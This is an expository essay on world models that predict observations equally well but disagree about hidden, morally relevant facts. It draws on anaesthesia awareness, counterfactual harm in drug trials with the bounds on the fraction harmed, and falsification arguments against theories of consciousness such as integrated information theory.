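# World models that predict equally well but disagree about morally relevant facts

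## What it means for two models to predict equally well and still disagree

A world model is a description of how the world works that assigns probabilities to observations. Examples include a weather simulation and the picture of a room that a robot builds from its camera feed. Most world models predict using things nobody observes directly, such as atoms or other people's moods, so two models can give every observation exactly the same probability and still disagree about what is unobserved. Some of these disagreements matter morally. For example, one model may imply that a patient is in agony, or that a treatment killed someone who would otherwise have lived, while the other does not.

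Philosophers of science call a case underdetermined when the evidence fits two or more rival theories equally well. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, counts John Stuart Mill as a precursor because Mill warned that two conflicting hypotheses can sometimes both account for all the known phenomena. Economists and statisticians study much the same problem and call it a failure of identification. Manski, an economist, thinks the two groups have hardly used each other's work. This is a pity, since the economists have the mathematics and have thought harder about how to act before the question is settled.

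Suppose patients given a certain anaesthetic lie still during surgery and don't complain afterwards. In model N (for "no pain"), the drug blocks pain. In model F (for "felt"), patients feel the whole operation but can't move, and the drug erases their memory of it. Both models predict that patients will lie still and not complain.

Daniel Dennett imagined a drug of this sort in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978). As Rapaport (2011) summarises it, the fictional "amnestic" leaves the pain, paralyses the body so that no pain behaviour appears, and erases the memory. Pharmacology has since made such a drug a little more plausible. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes experiments with etomidate, a real anaesthetic, on mice that lacked one kind of receptor component. The drug sedated them about as much as it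 sedated ordinary mice but no longer impaired their memory, so forgetting and sedation must run through partly separate mechanisms. Asking patients afterwards is a poor check, because consciousness during anaesthesia rarely leaves an explicit memory, according to *General Anesthesia*. Stillness is also a poor check. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* reports that every participant in one study who came round from ketamine described long, vivid dreams, though the drug had made them unresponsive. These findings don't show that any drug in use works as F describes, but they do show that a patient's stillness and lack of memories are weaker evidence of a painless operation than they seem.

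### The parts of a world model

A quantity is observable if the agent's senses, instruments or records can register it. A latent variable is a quantity the model uses to explain the observations but the agent does not observe. Whether a quantity is observable therefore depends on the agent and its instruments. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, count a variable as observable for an agent if the agent has immediate access to it when making a decision, and as latent otherwise. They illustrate this with Neptune. Astronomers first inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so for them it was a latent variable in a model of the solar system. It became observable for Johann Galle in 1846, when he found it with a telescope.

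In the hospital, the chart and the patient's later answers are observable and the pain is latent. (If F is true, the pain is anything but hidden from the patient while it lasts. The trouble is that the patient keeps no record.)

A model's ontology is the kinds of things and variables it contains. N and F share an ontology, since both contain patients, pains and memories, but other pairs of models do not. *Natural Latents* (2025), a mathematical paper on translating between models, starts from two models that make the same predictions about the observables but whose latent variables may be completely different. One can imagine a third model of the operating theatre that predicts every chart as well as N and F do but contains only nerve cells and electrical currents, with no variable called pain.

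A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. If people care about pain, and not merely about complaints, their utility function takes a latent variable as its input. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a smiling face that may be a rictus grin.

In symbols, let *a* be an action, *o* an observation, *z* the latent variables and *M* a model. The model supplies a probability for each hidden state, P(z | a, M), and a probability for each observation given the hidden state, P(o | z, a, M). Its prediction adds up over all the hidden states:

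P(o | a, M) = Σ_z P(o | z, a, M) · P(z | a, M)

Two models are observationally equivalent, for a stated set of observations and actions, when

P(o | a, N) = P(o | a, F) for every *o* and *a* in the set.

They still differ about the hidden facts if, for some observation and action,

P(z | o, a, N) ≠ P(z | o, a, F).

Two models can predict equally well and still disagree because a model's probability for an observation is a sum over hidden states, and different terms can add up to the same total. For example, let z = 1 mean that the patient felt pain. Given the cheap drug, a still body and no complaint, the probability that z = 1 is 0 under N and 1 under F.

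For a world that changes over time, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes a world model as a pair (p, T). Here *p* gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, and *T* gives the probability that an action moves the world from one hidden state to another. At each step, the agent updates its belief about the current hidden state by using *T* to predict what has changed and then correcting that prediction with the new observation. Levine's utility function takes the whole trajectory as input, including the hidden states, so it can count a pain that has no effect on any observation.

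### What unlimited data would settle

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a stated kind, under stated assumptions, would fix its value uniquely. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) begins from the usual definition for statistical models. Given a family of distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ, the parameter is identifiable if the map from θ to P_θ is injective, which means that no two values of θ give the same distribution. In the hospital example, θ takes the values N and F, and P_θ is the distribution of charts. Both values give the same distribution, so even infinitely many charts would not identify which model is true.

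Disagreement between models that predict equally well is a problem of identification, which means it would persist even if the sample grew without bound. Manski holds that such problems are often the dominant ones. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) points out that a quantity may also be identifiable but hard to estimate from the data at hand. The same paper stresses that identification is always relative to a target, a distribution of observed data and a set of assumptions, so changing any of these may change whether the target is identifiable.

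Data that don't determine a quantity often still narrow its range. The identified set is the set of values that remain compatible with unlimited data. In an example from Meza (2026), *Partial Identification under Imperfect Measurement*, 40 per cent of a population work and earn more than some threshold, 40 per cent work and earn less, and 20 per cent do not work and have unrecorded incomes. If *t* is the share of non-workers with incomes above the threshold, the share of the whole population above it is 0.4 + 0.2*t*. Since *t* could be anything from 0 to 1, the identified set for the population share is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, and a bigger survey of the same kind would not narrow it.

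In general, a rule *f* turns the complete data X*, including the hidden parts, into the records X, so X = f(X*). A distribution over the complete data is compatible if applying *f* to it reproduces the whole distribution of the records. The identified set consists of every value the target takes under at least one compatible distribution.

In the anaesthetic example, the target is the share of patients on the cheap drug who felt pain. The rule *f* keeps the chart and leaves out the pain, so the charts alone are compatible with every share from 0 to 1. If we assume that the drug works the same way in everybody, only 0 and 1 remain. That rules out infinitely many candidates but barely helps in choosing a drug, because the best case and the worst case are both still possible.

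*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes a decision maker in this position. Her payoff depends on a quantity that is not identifiable, and she considers several probability distributions over the values in the identified set. She can learn from data which set contains the true value but not where in the set it lies, so her beliefs about where it lies must come from something other than the data.

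### Four strengths of equivalence

Whether two models are observationally equivalent depends on which observations and actions are considered. In the weakest sense, they are equivalent if they fit the data so far equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each. The total rules out six oranges, but it leaves open whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Looking in the bag would settle it. Such underdetermination may be transient, and much of ordinary science consists of getting rid of it.

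In a stronger version, the two models predict all passive data equally well, meaning everything that one could ever record without interfering. Suppose children who play violent video games behave more aggressively. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or bullying may cause both. Each explanation can produce the same correlation, however many children are observed, but an experiment that assigned the games at random could distinguish them. The same problem applies to AI systems that learn about the world from video. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) lists it as an error to treat skill at predicting how a passive recording continues as evidence about what would happen if someone intervened.

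Equivalence under every action that the agent can take is a stronger condition still, but two models can meet it and disagree about what would happen if something else changed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with two models of a medical problem. The agent chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. A hidden cause with five equally likely values influences both the patient's blood pressure and the outcome. In both models, treatment 0 succeeds in two patients out of five and treatment 1 in three out of five, and success is related to blood pressure in the same way. An agent that only chooses treatments can therefore never tell the models apart, however much experience it has. Then the patients start taking a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. By the equations of the first model, treatment 1 now succeeds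 in four patients out of five and treatment 0 in only one. In the second model, treatment 0 succeeds in four out of five and treatment 1 in two, so the models now disagree about which treatment is better.

In the strongest sense, two models predict equally well when they agree on the result of every experiment that anyone could run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the classic example from Bas van Fraassen. Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest, but his laws yield exactly the same predictions if it drifts at constant velocity, and nobody inside it could detect the drift. Equivalence this strong is hard to establish in general. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin object that what counts as observable changes as people build new instruments, so two theories can be judged equivalent only relative to a state of science. Still, no instrument seems likely to settle some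 cases. John Earman notes that general relativity permits universes with different global shapes that even an observer who lived forever could not tell apart.

Models that are equivalent at one strength are also equivalent at every weaker strength, provided that merely watching counts as one of the actions. N and F are equivalent at the third strength, for a hospital that can choose a drug, watch the patient and ask questions afterwards. They are not equivalent at the fourth, because a researcher might block the loss of memory, or use the isolated forearm test, which keeps the paralysing drug out of one arm so that the patient can squeeze a hand on command. Some of the harder cases have no comparable test that could separate the models, so conclusions about one kind of case need checking before they are applied to the other.

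### Relabelling and real rivalry

Many models that predict equally well differ only in notation. The simplest case in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) is probabilistic principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements with a few hidden coordinates. Rotating the hidden axes by any angle leaves every prediction unchanged, so there is no need to worry about which rotation is the true one.

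Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, describe a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. One model stores the red block in its first slot and the blue block in its second, and another model does the reverse. If the robot's actions undergo the same swap, the two models can lead to identical predictions and decisions. Strong identifiability would require the data to pick out one of them, and Kori and Russo think this is rarely the right thing to ask for. They settle for identifiability up to equivalence, where all the models that fit the data differ only by transformations that preserve the relevant meaning. For decisions, such a transformation *T* has to preserve utility:

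Ũ(a, T(s)) = U(a, s)

Here *U* and *Ũ* are the two models' utility functions, *a* is an action and *s* is a state. A state and its translation must have the same utility.

This condition separates N and F from the two blocks. For patients on the cheap drug, treating "pain" in F as another name for "no pain" in N makes the predictions match but not the utilities, because it turns a terrible state into a harmless one. The renaming is also unjustified because in both models the same variable, pain, makes a patient without any anaesthetic scream.

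*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) gives a test for distinguishing the two situations. A task is identifiable if any two equivalent fits of the model give the same output for it. Suppose the task is choosing a drug. Rotating axes or swapping slots doesn't change the choice, as long as the utilities are transformed to match, but replacing N with F can reverse it.

### When the dearer drug is worth its price

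Suppose the hospital can also buy a more expensive drug that is certain to block pain. It costs 5 units more than the cheap one, and an operation that the patient feels is as bad as spending 100 units.

| | Cost if N is true | Cost if F is true |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap drug | 0 | 100 |
| Dearer drug | 5 | 5 |

Let *q* be the hospital's credence in F, that is, its degree of belief that F is true, and 1 − *q* its credence in N. The cheap drug does harm of 100 if F is true and none if N is true, so its expected harm is 100*q*. The more expensive drug costs an extra 5 either way, so it is the better choice when *q* exceeds 5 per cent. At a credence of 20 per cent, the cheap drug's expected harm is 20, and the hospital should pay the extra 5. At 1 per cent, the expected harm is 1, and the cheap drug is the better choice. The threshold is the extra price divided by the harm. If the harm were 1,000,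 the threshold would be 0.5 per cent, so a hospital can think F very improbable and still have good reason to buy the more expensive drug.

The numbers are stipulated, and people would also dispute how bad a forgotten agony is. The deeper difficulty is that ten thousand quiet operations leave *q* unchanged, because by Bayes' theorem the odds between two models shift only when one of them gave the observations a higher probability than the other. A hospital that starts with a credence of 4 per cent will therefore keep using the cheap drug for ever, while a neighbouring hospital that starts with 6 per cent will never use it. Both see patients lie still and hear no complaints, so neither ever gets a reason to change its mind. Neither would gain anything by paying for more charts of the usual kind, since these could not alter its decision.

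The problem arises only for an agent that cares about the pain itself. Levine also describes agents whose goal is a probability distribution *g* over the observations they would like to receive. Apart from a bonus for gaining information, pursuing such a goal amounts to maximising the sum of log g(x) over the observations *x*. If the desired observations are satisfied patients, still bodies and low bills, the cheap drug scores higher at every value of *q*, so there is no threshold at which the agent would switch drugs, even though its patients are in agony under F.

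### What the models can differ about, and what to do

In the anaesthetic case, the models disagree about welfare, meaning how well or badly things go for a being that both models include. Models can also disagree about persons, such as whether there is a subject at all, or whether the one who wakes up is the one who went to sleep. Disagreements about consequences are more mundane and probably more common. A medical trial can establish how many patients die with a treatment and how many die without it, without establishing how many the treatment killed and how many it saved.

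There are five main views on how an agent that cares about such facts should choose. The first is that a difference no one can observe should not affect choice, so the hospital may treat N and F as the same model and save its money. The second is to look for a test that tells the models apart, because its supporters expect better data and stronger assumptions to single one out. The third is to believe the simplest model that fits the observations and act on that. The fourth, aimed at agents whose ontology differs from that of the people they serve, is to carry values from one model to another by finding what in the new model corresponds to what people cared about in the old one. The fifth, held by Manski among others, is to act on all the models that remain, without accepting any one of them as true.

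## Who is harmed: trial results that fit different numbers of victims

Suppose a hospital tests a new drug for a deadly disease against the old one. A coin toss decides which drug each patient gets, the trial is large enough to make chance differences negligible, and nobody drops out. On the old drug 50 per cent of patients survive, and on the new one 60 per cent, so switching would save ten more lives in every hundred. But the result doesn't show how many patients the new drug would kill who would have lived on the old one. It could be none, or it could be 40 in every hundred if the new drug also saves 50 who would have died on the old one.

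Every death here is on record, unlike the pain in the anaesthetic case, which left no trace in the records. The hidden fact is what would have happened to the same patient on the other drug.

### Two outcomes, only one of which happens

Statisticians give each patient two potential outcomes: Y(0), what would happen on the old drug, and Y(1), what would happen on the new one. Write 1 for survival and 0 for death. Every patient then belongs to one of four types, and models that mix the types quite differently can fit the same trial. Here are three of them, in patients per hundred:

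| | Live on either drug | Saved by the new drug | Killed by the new drug | Die on either drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No victims | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Independent outcomes | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Most victims | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

In every row, the 50 patients who survive on the old drug are those who would survive on either drug plus those whom the new drug kills. The 60 who survive on the new drug are those who would survive on either drug plus those whom it saves.

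The coin toss makes the two arms of the trial alike on average, so the survival rate in each arm shows what would happen if everyone took that drug. These rates fix the share of patients with Y(0) = 1 and the share with Y(1) = 1, but not the share with both, because no patient is in both arms. A larger trial would not solve this problem. For a complaint like headaches, one could give the same person both treatments in turn, but Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, point out that this requires strong assumptions about how the first treatment affects the response to the second. This method does not work when the outcome is death.

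The same problem arises outside medicine. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) imagines a test of two versions of a website in which half the users shown each version click. If version B makes no difference to anyone, it harms no one. If it stops everyone who would have clicked on version A from clicking and gets everyone else to click, it harms half the users. If each user's responses to the two versions are independent, it harms a quarter. Kallus concludes that a zero average effect does not show that a change is harmless.

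### How far the data narrow the number

Kallus calls the unknown quantity the fraction negatively affected. Call it *h*:

h = P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0)

Let p₀ and p₁ be the survival rates on the old and the new drug. Everyone whom the new drug kills would have survived on the old one, so *h* cannot exceed p₀. They all die on the new drug, so *h* cannot exceed 1 − p₁ either. And if survival is lower on the new drug, its victims must at least account for the drop. Therefore

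max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

With rates of 50 and 60 per cent, the lower bound on the share of people harmed is 0 and the upper bound is 0.4, the smaller of 0.5 and 0.4. These bounds are sharp, meaning they are the tightest the data allow. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits them to Gadbury and colleagues, who derived them in 2004.

The interval can shrink if the hospital knows more about its patients. Let X stand for whatever is on file before treatment, such as age or a blood test, and let μ(X, 0) and μ(X, 1) be the survival rates of patients with those characteristics on the two drugs. Kallus applies the same reasoning within each group and then averages over the groups:

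E[max{μ(X, 0) − μ(X, 1), 0}] ≤ h ≤ E[min{μ(X, 0), 1 − μ(X, 1)}]

Suppose half the patients test positive for some marker. The new drug raises survival from 10 to 80 per cent in the positive group but lowers it from 90 to 40 per cent in the negative group. Overall survival is still 50 per cent without the new drug and 60 per cent with it. The new drug kills at most 10 per cent of the positive group and between 50 and 60 per cent of the negative group, so *h* now lies between 25 and 35 per cent.

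The hospital would then give the new drug only to patients who test positive, raising overall survival to 85 per cent. Up to 10 per cent of patients might still do better on the drug they don't get. Kallus shows that once each group receives the treatment that is better for it on average, data of this kind can never prove that any such patients exist.

The interval narrows to a single value only in special cases. By Kallus's identifiability theorem, *h* is identifiable for a switch of the whole population if and only if, in almost every group that X distinguishes, the outcome is certain under at least one of the treatments. For example, if everyone in a group dies on the old drug, switching to the new one can't kill anyone who would otherwise have lived. Patients with the same chart rarely all live or all die, so the theorem's condition is seldom met.

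Kallus tried the method on a French experiment that compared standard benefits for unemployed people with counselling from a public agency and counselling from private firms. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling slightly raised the average rate of re-employment, so a ministry might well make the switch, especially if it saved money. The lower bound on the share of people harmed was zero when Kallus ignored the participants' characteristics. Using them raised the bound above zero, and the bottom of its confidence interval was also above zero. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. Each change would therefore leave some people out of work who would otherwise have found a job, though nobody can say exactly who they are.

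By the formula, the lower bound on harm is above zero exactly when some group that the data can distinguish does worse on average after the change. An ordinary subgroup analysis would find the same group if it included the right subgroups.

### Harm by one route and benefit by another

A treatment may also help a person in one way while hurting them in another. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) split the fraction negatively affected into direct and indirect harm. For a cancer drug that attacks the tumour but has toxic side effects, the direct harm is the share of patients who would be worse off on the drug even if toxicity stayed at the level it would have had without the drug. The indirect harm is the share whom the change in toxicity then makes worse off.

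These shares do not add up to the total. In one of their examples, the direct effect harms half the population and the indirect effect exactly cancels that harm. For the other half, the indirect effect does the harm and the direct effect cancels it, so each path harms half the people but nobody ends up worse off.

Yan and colleagues applied this to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier studies had found that the adults' mental health improved on average, but Yan and colleagues estimated that the offer worsened it for between 34 and 48 per cent of them. For harm that did not occur through changes in neighbourhood poverty, the range was 32 to 46 per cent, or at least 27 per cent after allowing for sampling error. The range for harm through such changes was almost uninformative, at 4 to 94 per cent.

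These figures count any worsening of the distress score as harm, however slight. The split by path also assumes that no unmeasured factor affected both where people ended up living and how they felt, which randomising the vouchers cannot guarantee. The lower bound for direct harm also depends on the estimator, and a simpler one, which Yan and colleagues consider more biased, put it at only 12 per cent.

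### When the number of victims changes the choice

Whether the hospital needs to know *h* depends on how it weighs a death it causes against a life it saves. Let *b* be the share of patients whom the new drug saves. The average effect is b − h, and the trial identifies it. If each life saved counts as 1 and each death caused counts as −L, the value of switching is

V = b − L·h = (b − h) − (L − 1)·h

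This is the average effect minus (L − 1) times the fraction harmed. At L = 1 the last term is zero, and the new drug is worth 0.10 whichever row of the table is true. At L = 2 it is worth 0.10 if there are no victims, −0.10 if the outcomes are independent and −0.30 if there are as many victims as possible. So two models that predict the same deaths in the trial can lead to opposite decisions about whether to use the drug.

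For L above 1, switching is better when *h* is less than (b − h)/(L − 1). Since *h* is at most 0.4 here and the average effect is 0.1, the new drug is better under every model as long as L is below 1.25. For a larger L, the trial alone does not determine which drug is better, and the view that an agent should act on all the remaining models has to cover that case. The blood test raises the lower bound on *h* to 0.25, so at L = 2 giving the new drug to everyone is worse than keeping the old one, whichever model is true.

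Another way of counting harm could avoid the problem, but only if its utility function is additive. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) call a utility function additive if it scores each potential outcome separately and adds up the scores. Koch and Imai had already shown that additive functions are the largest class whose expected value the data can identify. In this example, an additive function requires L = 1.

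### Whether anyone should count the victims

The usual reason for setting L above 1 is the doctor's maxim "first, do no harm", read as meaning that killing a patient with a drug is worse than failing to save one by withholding it. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, argue that doctors should therefore consider the separate probabilities of benefit and harm, not only the average effect. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They defend standard decision theory, which compares the expected outcomes of each treatment without considering what would have happened to the same patient under the other.

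In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) doubt that Mueller and Pearl's definition of harm is the one used in medicine. Suppose two drugs have the same survival rate but kill different patients. A doctor who prescribes either drug has met the standard of due care, even though some of her patients who die would have survived on the other. Sarvet and Stensrud suggest that a doctor does harm when she gives a treatment with a worse expected result than the alternative, given the relevant facts known about the patient.

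Giving harm extra weight also requires treating one option as doing something and the other as leaving things alone. That distinction is natural between a drug and a placebo but somewhat arbitrary between two drugs. If the drug with 60 per cent survival had been the standard one, the patients it saves would have been the victims of a switch to the other. A hospital that sets L at 2, guesses that *h* is 20 per cent and keeps the old drug will have ten more deaths per hundred patients than if it had switched, and it won't be able to identify any patient it spared.

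Mueller and Pearl's best-known example is meant to show that doctors need counterfactuals. In an invented trial, 49 per cent of men survive with a drug and 21 per cent without it. The trial results alone are compatible with the drug killing no one. Mueller and Pearl then add data on men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Together, the two datasets imply that it would kill exactly 21 per cent of men.

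Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, find the same danger using ordinary averages. The records show how men who choose the drug fare with it, and the trial shows how all men fare with it. Together they reveal how the men who decline the drug would have fared with it. The same calculation reveals how the men who choose it would have fared without it. The drug lowers the risk of death by 70 percentage points among men who would choose it and raises it by 70 points among men who would decline it. The exact figure of 21 per cent can be calculated only because the first group would all die without the drug and the second would all die with it. Dawid and Senn call such certainty "a most unusual state of affairs".

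Sarvet and Stensrud also prove in general that, with both kinds of data, a counterfactual analysis detects harm exactly when the drug does harm on average either to those who would choose it or to those who would decline it. Counterfactuals are therefore not the only way to expose a dangerous drug. In the trial with rates of 50 and 60 per cent, neither analysis detects any harm, yet at L = 2 the new drug is the wrong choice if it kills more than one patient in ten. The remaining disagreement is about whether L should be above 1, which a theorem about detecting harm can't settle.

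Critics also object that a rule based on *h* is useless because *h* is unknown. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, answer that a doctor only needs to know whether *h* is above or below the threshold. They return to the trial with rates of 49 and 21 per cent and set L at 3, which makes the threshold 0.28/2 = 0.14. The trial alone allows *h* to be as high as 0.21. Adding a made-up study of patients who chose for themselves, different from Mueller and Pearl's, lowers this upper limit to 0.16, which is still above the threshold. If one also assumes that the drug never reduces anybody's chance of recovery, the limit falls to 0.115 and the rule favours treatment. In another example, which Dawid and Senn had used to show that *h* remains unidentified, the bounds settle the choice without any such assumption.

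A different objection is that counting victims can lead in circles. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three options for latent tuberculosis:

- Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest keep the latent infection.
- Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with an extensively drug-resistant form.
- Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form.

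Sawant and Stensrud rank latent infection above both resistant forms and all three above death. Under this ranking, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics help at least as many as they harm compared with strong ones. But at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Part of the problem is that a head count gives avoiding nausea the same weight as avoiding death. Caring about counterfactuals does not require counting this way. Koch and colleagues reply that preferences over complete sets of potential outcomes can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. On their account, the circle of comparisons arises from reducing such preferences to a ranking of actual outcomes, two options at a time.

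### Fixed fates and luck

So far we have assumed that each patient's outcome on each drug is fixed. Gelman and Mikhaeil think this assumption causes much of the trouble. They imagine a player of Russian roulette who must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Anyone would choose the second. But if the first gun is the status quo and the two outcomes are independent, switching "saves" the player with probability 6/42 and "kills" him with probability 5/42. The average effect is 1/42, so at L = 2 the value of switching is 1/42 − 5/42 = −4/42, which implies that the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

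They contrast this with two antidotes to a deadly snakebite. One fails in the sixth of the population who have a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but switching antidotes would kill particular people because of their genetic condition, and extra weight on harm looks less absurd. For the guns, Gelman and Mikhaeil would give each player a probability of survival under each option and compare those probabilities before applying any extra weight, which favors the safer gun.

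Koch and colleagues reject this remedy. They show that one can average over chance first in more than one way, and that doing so can break one of the standard axioms. They also think the supposedly absurd preference can be reasonable in another setting. If 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest when released and 6/7 when a judge demands cash bail, bail lowers the rearrest rate. But if each defendant's outcome under bail is independent of the outcome under release, bail also causes the rearrest of 5 in every 42 defendants, who would have avoided it if released. A judge might well give more weight to the harm the state does by coercion.

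*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) offers a compromise between Pearl and Dawid that keeps counterfactuals but drops the assumption that every outcome is determined. Watson and Beckers show that dropping it doesn't affect the basic bounds, because models with and without chance allow exactly the same combinations of potential outcomes. But it changes what the share of people harmed means. If every user of Kallus's website has an even chance of clicking on either version, the model with chance still counts a quarter of them as harmed (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), although version B has not reduced anyone's chance of clicking. In a deterministic model with the same figure, B stops a particular quarter of the users from clicking. Someone could reasonably give extra weight to harm in the second case and none in the first. A trial comparing A and B cannot distinguish the two cases, but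 finding a trait that predicts who will click could.

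## Who feels and who survives: equal behaviour with different subjects

The patients in the drug trial all existed, and the hidden fact was what would have happened to each of them on the other drug. Two models can also predict exactly the same behaviour but disagree about whether there is anyone to harm. One model of a groaning machine may imply that it is in pain, while another implies that it feels nothing. One model of a journey may imply that the traveller arrived, while another implies that she died on the way and someone else woke up with her memories.

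### Two circuits for one tollbooth

In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) designed two circuits that could run a tollbooth whose barrier lifts after eight quarters. Both circuits count with three bits, which have exactly eight combinations, and pass through eight states in the same order. They differ only in which combination stands for which count. In the binary circuit, the combinations are ordinary binary numbers. One bit flips with every coin, the next flips only when that one is 1, and the last flips only when both the others are 1. Influence runs in one direction, so the bits have no feedback between them. For the scrambled circuit, Hanson and Walker assigned the combinations largely at random, so the bits have to influence one another in both directions.

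A driver can't tell which circuit is taking her money, but according to integrated information theory (IIT), the scrambled circuit is conscious, if only minimally, and the binary one is not. In IIT, consciousness is a kind of causal integration, measured by a number, Φ (phi), that is above zero only when the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. A system without feedback has a Φ of zero and so, according to the theory, feels nothing. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory has a similar consequence, because on his account people consciously see a picture only once signals from later visual areas have travelled back to earlier ones.

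### The unfolding argument

The same replacement is possible in principle for a brain, and Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, used this to object to both theories. In a network with feedback, the state at each moment depends on the input and on the network's own previous state:

h_t = σ(W·h_{t−1} + U·x_t)

Here h_t is the state at time *t*, x_t is the input, *W* and *U* are connection strengths, and σ is a fixed function that every unit applies. An engineer can get the same result over ten steps without feedback by building ten copies of the network, each passing its state to the next. Doerig and colleagues call this unfolding. They cite theorems showing that feed-forward networks, in which signals only move forward, can approximate the input-output behaviour of any network with feedback to any desired accuracy.

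Their argument has four premises:

- Science relies on physical measurements, and in research on consciousness these ultimately depend on what subjects report. This settles what counts as data.
- For any network with feedback there is a feed-forward network with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa. This supplies a twin.
- No experiment can tell the twins apart unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings. The reports will therefore be the same for both.
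- Researchers can't treat any kind of brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because the link between the two is what they are trying to find. This stops a defender of IIT from opening up the feed-forward twin, seeing no feedback and declaring it unconscious.

If the theorists grant that the feed-forward twin is conscious, their theory is false. If they deny that it is, no experiment could count against their claim, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is then outside science.

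They illustrate this with an imaginary hearing implant. A surgeon replaces the areas of a patient's brain that process sound with a feed-forward device that receives and sends the same signals. The rest of her brain works as before, so she still says that she hears the rain and enjoys it. IIT still implies that her experience has changed. Doerig and colleagues argue that, in an extreme case, a system could report seeing a cat while IIT implied that it was smelling ham. Presumably a system could also report contentment while IIT implied that it was in pain.

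Nobody has built an unfolded brain, which would usually need far more neurons than the original. Doerig and colleagues accept that Φ may be a good marker of consciousness in people, because a brain that has to fit inside a skull processes information more efficiently when it is highly integrated. But they object to identifying consciousness with the wiring.

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, because scientists often establish a marker in clear cases and then rely on it in unclear ones, and feedback might serve as such a marker. But feedback and function occur together in ordinary people, so data from people can show that both accompany consciousness without showing which of them matters. The feed-forward twin has the function without the feedback. IIT and its rivals can also agree about every signal in the twin and every word it will utter. Their disagreement is therefore harder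 to settle than the one about the anaesthetic, where a researcher could at least free the patient's forearm and ask her to squeeze.

### From feedback to almost any theory

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalised the objection. They divide the data from an experiment into two parts. Researchers apply a theory to internal data *i*, such as a brain scan, to predict what the subject experiences, and they use her reports or behaviour *r* to infer what she experiences. The theory fails the test if the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones:

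inf(r) ∉ pred(i)

Now we replace the subject with a system that gives the same reports but has different internal data, i′, for which the theory predicts an incompatible experience. Since the reports are the same, so is the inferred experience. But pred(i) and pred(i′) share no experiences, so the inferred experience can't belong to both, and the theory's prediction must conflict with it for at least one of the two systems.

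Kleiner and Hoel call this a substitution. A conventional computer that emulates a brain would also count, so a substitution doesn't have to involve feedback. If internal data can vary freely while the reports stay the same, every possible report allows a substitution. They conclude that either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong.

A theorist could try to avoid the problem by making the predictions depend on the reports. For a behaviourist, being in pain is acting as if in pain, so prediction and inference always agree. Kleiner and Hoel prove that a theory whose internal data are a function of the reports is either already falsified or unfalsifiable. They think the problem is peculiar to consciousness. Physicists can test whether temperature depends on the energy of particles by measuring each with a different instrument. No instrument measures experience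 directly, and on the usual assumptions the brain scan and the report both depend only on the subject's physical state.

But Kleiner and Hoel overstate the first half of their dilemma. Suppose a brain and a computer both report pain, but only the brain feels it. Inferring pain from the report is then correct for the brain and wrong for the computer, and a theory that distinguishes them can be right about both. Their argument works only if the same report should be trusted equally whatever system makes it.

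Kleiner and Hoel consider trusting reports only from humans. They object that if a complex animal acted as if it were in pain while a theory predicted no pain, researchers would have to accept the theory's prediction every time. That would be a serious drawback, especially because the animal's pain could be ignored. They also suspect that brain stimulation might produce substitutions within people. Still, researchers could take a position between trusting only humans and trusting all sources equally, by giving a report more weight the more its source resembles the people for whom the theory has already worked well.

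### Theories about what a system does

Doerig and colleagues had exempted functionalist theories, which identify consciousness with what a system does, however its parts are connected. On global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when a system broadcasts it to many specialised parts. Doerig and colleagues sketch a feed-forward version in which each layer copies the information to the next and other networks can read from any layer.

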